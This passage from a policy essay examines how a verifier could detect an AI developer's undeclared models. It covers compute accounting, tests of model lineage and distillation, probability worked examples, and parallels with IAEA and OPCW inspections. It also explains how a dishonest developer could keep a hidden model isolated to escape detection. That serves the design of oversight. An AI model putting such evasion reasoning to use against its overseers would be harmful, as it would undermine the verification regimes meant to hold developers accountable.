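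The weights make this kind of exaggeration harder. The verifier can count the parameters in the file, so under the C = 6ND formula the developer would have to exaggerate the number of training tokens. The verifier can then ask for the data and re-run parts of the training.

Tests of whether one model was derived from another can reveal double counting. Suppose the developer says it trained models B and C separately from scratch, with 10²⁶ FLOP each, but their weights turn out to be related. If C is a fine-tuned version of B that took only 1 per cent as much compute, the developer has overstated its training compute by almost 10²⁶ FLOP. Correcting the entry would make the unexplained remainder larger and more accurate.

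The parameter count also helps the verifier estimate how much computing power went to inference, which takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. If the developer's models each have 200 billion active parameters and together processed 10¹⁵ tokens for customers during the year, inference took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier can take the number of tokens from billing records and check the size of the models against their weights.

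Some experiments also produce weights. A developer that keeps the checkpoints from its failed and exploratory runs can show them to the verifier, along with the logs, to account for more of its research. Suppose it can explain another 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP this way.

| Item | FLOP | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total work by the chips | 12.6 × 10²⁶ | Chip count and power sensors |
| Training A, B and C | −3.0 × 10²⁶ | Weights, token records and re-running |
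| Answering customers' queries | −4.0 × 10²⁶ | Weights and billing records |
| Documented experiments and failed runs | −3.5 × 10²⁶ | Logs, checkpoints and re-running |
| Still unexplained | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | None |

The remainder has fallen from 9.6 × 10²⁶ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is also less sensitive to errors about the declared models. If the verifier had only outside estimates of the compute used to train A, B and C, accurate to within a factor of three, the total for those models could be anything from 1 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With an estimate accurate to within 10 per cent, the uncertainty is only 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP either way.

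The largest remaining error would then be in the total. If the total is uncertain by 10 per cent, the unexplained work could be between about 0.8 × 10²⁶ and 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even if every other figure is exact. The verifier could rule out an undeclared run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on these chips, but not one at the EU threshold. To narrow the range, the verifier would need better measurements of the chips or a fuller record of the developer's experiments, because further study of A, B and C would not reduce the error in the total.

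## Judging what the evidence supports

The verifier now has test results for models A, B and C, a survey of released models, and an account of the developer's compute with a gap in it. It has to decide what to conclude about D, a model it has never seen and that may not exist.

### Why no test on other models can reveal an isolated one

Suppose the developer never used D as the parent or teacher of any model the verifier can examine, or to produce data for one. Those models then have exactly the weights they would have had if D had never existed. Tests on a model use only its weights or its answers, so no test on those models can reveal D, because the results would be the same without it (or equally likely, if the test involves chance).

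Even a more sensitive test would not detect an isolated model, because the model leaves no trace to find. This limit applies only to tests on models. D still needed chips, electricity and staff, and any of these might reveal it.

A model can also influence another through what engineers learn from training it, which complicates the argument slightly. Suppose the developer's engineers discovered while training D that a certain mixture of data works well, and then used that mixture for C. C's weights differ from what they would have been without D, so D contributed something. But C would have come out the same if the engineers had got the idea from a small experiment or a published paper, so examining C would not show the verifier where the idea came from.

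### How often would a strong model stay isolated?

A developer that spends heavily on a strong model usually wants to use it, often to train other models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a method that most leading developers adopted this year. Reinforcement learning in one skill tends to erode skills a model learned earlier, so developers train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then distil all the experts into a single student model. The student writes answers, and the experts act as teachers by grading every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this process for DeepSeek's latest series, and Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

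These experts are weaker evidence about D than they seem. According to Hugging Face, they are usually checkpoints of the same base model as the student. Under the European Commission's approach, they would count as part of the released model, so a developer could omit them and its list would still be complete.

A separate large model such as D is more like Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta used to train its smaller Llama 4 models while Behemoth was still unreleased. Crouse (2025) reported in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* that Meta had then postponed Behemoth's release until an unspecified date in the autumn.

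Some researchers expect this pattern to continue. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. One interviewee predicted that companies would withhold a large base model, partly to stop competitors distilling it, but would distil it themselves into the cheaper models they sell. This distillation would leave traces in models a verifier can access. But only one person made this forecast, and the 25 interviewees were a small, self-selected group from the 182 people invited.

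Other internal uses would leave no trace in the weights. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the tasks through which an internal model can shape its developer's work: AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining infrastructure. Of these, only generating training data necessarily produces material for training another model. If D fixed a bug in C's training software, C's weights would look the same as if a human engineer had fixed it.

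Isolation can also be temporary. Leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Even if D has influenced nothing so far, the developer may use it to train another model next year, so the verifier should repeat its tests whenever the developer declares a new model.

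Most of this evidence concerns developers with no particular reason to hide a model. A developer that deliberately breaks an agreement can read the published work on lineage and distillation tests and avoid using D to make anything it will have to hand over. That restriction would hardly limit it if it wants D for cyberattacks or weapons research. It could even use D to train further models, as long as it hid those too.

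Nobody seems to have counted how many strong models stay isolated. They are probably uncommon among models that a commercial developer carelessly leaves off its list, and much more common among models that somebody tries to hide.

### A worked example

Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer has an undeclared model. Tests on the declared and released models have a 24 per cent chance of raising an alarm, such as an unexplained relationship between B and C, if an undeclared model exists, and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm if none does.

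All three figures are assumptions. The 24 per cent figure would be right if, for example, half of undeclared models were isolated and the tests raised an alarm for 43 per cent of the rest. The 5 per cent figure may be optimistic, because the teacher test often named the wrong model when the true teacher was missing.

With these figures, 1,000 developers would on average divide up like this:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
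|---|---|---|---|
| Has an undeclared model | 48 | 152 | 200 |
| Has none | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

Of the 912 developers with clean results, 152 (about 17 per cent) have an undeclared model, so a clean result lowers the estimated probability of an undeclared model only from 20 to 17 per cent. An alarm raises it to about 55 per cent, since 48 of the 88 alarms are genuine. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but nearly half of alarms are false, so it is a poor basis for an accusation.

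If the verifier is worried only about a fully isolated model, the tests are useless. The alarm rate is 5 per cent whether or not D exists, so the tests would raise 10 alarms among the 200 developers with a hidden model and 40 among the 800 without one. The estimated probability that a developer has a hidden model stays at 20 per cent after either a clean result or an alarm.

Now add a compute check that detects 80 per cent of undeclared models, isolated or not, and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest developers. If its errors are independent of those in the model tests, the results combine as follows:

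| Tests on models | Compute check | Chance of an undeclared model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 4 per cent |
| Alarm | Clean | 20 per cent |
| Clean | Alarm | 76 per cent |
| Alarm | Alarm | 95 per cent |

Most of the reduction in the estimate comes from the compute check. A clean compute check alone would lower the estimate to 5 per cent, and clean model tests would lower it by only one more percentage point, to 4 per cent.

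The two checks probably don't fail independently, because a developer careful enough to isolate D will probably also hide the chips carefully. The effect is limited in this example, because the two checks together cannot miss more models than the compute check misses alone. Even if the other check missed all of those models too, the estimate would be about 5 per cent.

The 80 per cent detection rate is a more dangerous assumption. It might be reasonable for a very large run at a registered data centre, but much too high for a run just above the EU threshold or one at a site the verifier hasn't found. If the true rate were 30 per cent, two clean results would leave the estimate at about 13 per cent. The estimate also depends on the starting figure. With the 80 per cent detection rate, a more suspicious verifier that started at 50 per cent would still be at about 14 per cent after two clean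 results.

### How to word a finding

A clean result supports the finding "no indication found" but not "none exists", which is a claim about everything the developer has done. Even "no indication found" can mislead, because a verifier that hardly looked could truthfully report it. The finding should therefore state which models the verifier examined, which tests it ran and when, and how large an undeclared training run it would probably have detected.

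The IAEA grades its language in this way. For 2024, it drew the broader conclusion for 75 states. For another 61 with both agreements in force, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

Inspectors need to word their findings differently when they can't look. In June 2026 the IAEA told its Board that until Iran applied the Additional Protocol, the agency would "not be in a position to provide credible assurance" that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. An agency shut out of a country may find no indications of either, but it would be misleading to report this as the result of a search.

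An AI verifier could grade its findings similarly.

| What the verifier has | A finding this supports | A finding that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests on A, B and C | No indication that an undeclared model contributed to these three | The developer has no undeclared models |
| The same, plus a clean compute check | No indication of an undeclared run above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the registered data centres | The declaration is complete |
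| Proof that B and C are related, although the developer declared them as separate | At least one of the two entries is wrong | The developer is hiding their common parent |
| No access to the data centres | No assurance is possible about undeclared runs there | No indication of undeclared runs |

A verifier could also state its conclusion as a probability, such as the 90 per cent chance of compliance that Baker and colleagues give as an example. A number is harder to misread than an adjective, but the 4 per cent in the worked example would look far more precise than the guesses behind it. It would be better to give a range and list the assumptions used.

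The verifier also needs a way to stop pursuing a question without clearing the developer. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes how the agency handled Lavisan-Shian, a site that Iran had levelled. The agency assessed that Iran had processed undeclared uranium metal there. In January 2022 it kept that technical assessment but told Iran that the issue was "no longer outstanding at that stage", because further work was not worthwhile given how little information Iran was providing and how much time had passed.

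The same could happen if an AI developer had deleted D's weights and logs. Readers who see only that the issue is no longer outstanding might think the developer was innocent, so the verifier should always publish its assessment with that status.

### What to do after an alarm

Since many alarms will be false, the verifier should begin with the least intrusive response and ask the developer for an explanation. Under the Additional Protocol's model text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), inspectors who find an inconsistency must give the state a chance to clarify it before they request access, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. They may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, quoted by the Open Nuclear Network (2024), states should likewise try to clarify a concern first, but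 they keep their right to request an inspection.

The exception for delay matters more for AI, because a developer can delete a training log in seconds. The verifier should order the developer to preserve its logs and checkpoints at the same time as it asks the question. Even bulky evidence can vanish. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the Syrian army opened an investigation into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects under the chemical weapons treaty.)

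It is harder to decide how much the verifier should reveal. The IAEA gave Iran the detailed information behind its questions, which is fair to a state that has made an honest mistake. But a dishonest developer could shape its story to fit that information. For example, if the verifier reveals that a test identified A as C's teacher, the developer can just agree. It would be safer to ask for a full account of how C was trained before disclosing the test result.

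The verifier next asks for records that could confirm the explanation. For example, the developer may say that it made C from B but somebody forgot to record this. If that is true, C's earliest checkpoint should closely match B, and the data centre's logs should show that C's training started after B's weights existed. The verifier can also re-run the opening segment of C's training. Baker and colleagues suggest concentrating effort on the suspicious area, for example with more frequent random checks and more analysts. They add that the cost of such an investigation gives developers a reason to keep their declarations accurate.

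If the records are missing or contradict the explanation, the verifier should request access to the data centres and staff involved. If the developer cooperates, the verifier could also let its tests output more than a finding of compliance or non-compliance. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, inspectors might eventually read the developer's code, which would reveal confidential information. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. The Additional Protocol provides for managed access, which lets a state shield sensitive information as long as inspectors can still resolve the question.

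The developer may refuse an inspection, as North Korea did when the IAEA requested a special inspection. An agreement could make refusal itself a violation. But states tend not to demand challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful patron, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They propose that anomalies in computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

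That would remove one political obstacle, but at a 5 per cent false alarm rate it would also send inspectors to 40 of the 800 honest developers in the example. Developers would probably accept an automatic request for an explanation and records more readily than an automatic visit.

If the question remains open after all this, the verifier should report it as unresolved and say what information is missing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did this in Syria for over a decade. It verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, but kept reporting that the declaration could not "be considered as accurate and complete". In May 2026, 19 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014 were still open.

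By then a new government, in power since December 2024, was giving inspectors access and documents. That month a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Years of unresolved findings had kept the question open until a government was willing to help answer it, though they had not exposed the weapons. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that even now he does not believe a completely accurate declaration is achievable.

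A developer might try to exploit this patience by committing several small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties as a deterrent. These would sometimes punish honest developers, so an agreement would need to state in advance how many unresolved findings justify a partial penalty.

### How much assurance is enough?

Two clean results in the worked example leave a 4 per cent chance of an undeclared model, which one government might accept and another might not. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that what counts as adequate verification is settled politically. His example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how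 much uncertainty that government would tolerate rather than a calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, also argues that better monitoring can make agreements harder to reach. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance all training runs above a certain size. To verify compliance, each side might want details of the other's chips, network traffic and workloads. Those details could also reveal how quickly a rival can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work. AI makes it easier to draw such inferences from fragmentary data.

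A government that fears spying will restrict what it shares, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying.

This argument applies strongly to tests on weights, which require access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets and, in the example, reduce the estimate from 5 per cent to 4. Running the tests on secured computers would reduce the risk to those secrets. The weights are also useful for checking whether entries are true and for improving the compute accounts. But a government that wanted only reassurance about undeclared models could reasonably ask whether the tests were worth the risk.

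Daley answers his own warning by arguing that verification only has to make important cheating detectable in time for the other side to respond. It doesn't have to rule out every hidden model, and he writes that "We will not prove the negative." By this standard a small undeclared model may not matter, and even a modest detection rate can be enough if the verifier gets several chances. If the months are independent, a check with a 30 per cent chance of detecting a hidden run in any given month would have an 88 per cent chance of detecting a six-month run before it finished. But a verifier that doesn't know about a data centre will miss a run there every month.

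Forensic analysis can find traces of D in C only after the developer has trained both, and by then the developer may have copied or used D. In Daley's terms, this provides information but no warning. Chip monitoring can give a warning during training. However, he cautions that training compute will become a less reliable guide to danger as methods become more efficient and models gain abilities by using more compute when they answer.

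The reply reduces the political problem but doesn't remove it, because governments still have to agree on what counts as important and how early is early enough. Daley suggests they jointly test monitoring methods before their negotiating positions harden, to establish what each method can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI will need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.
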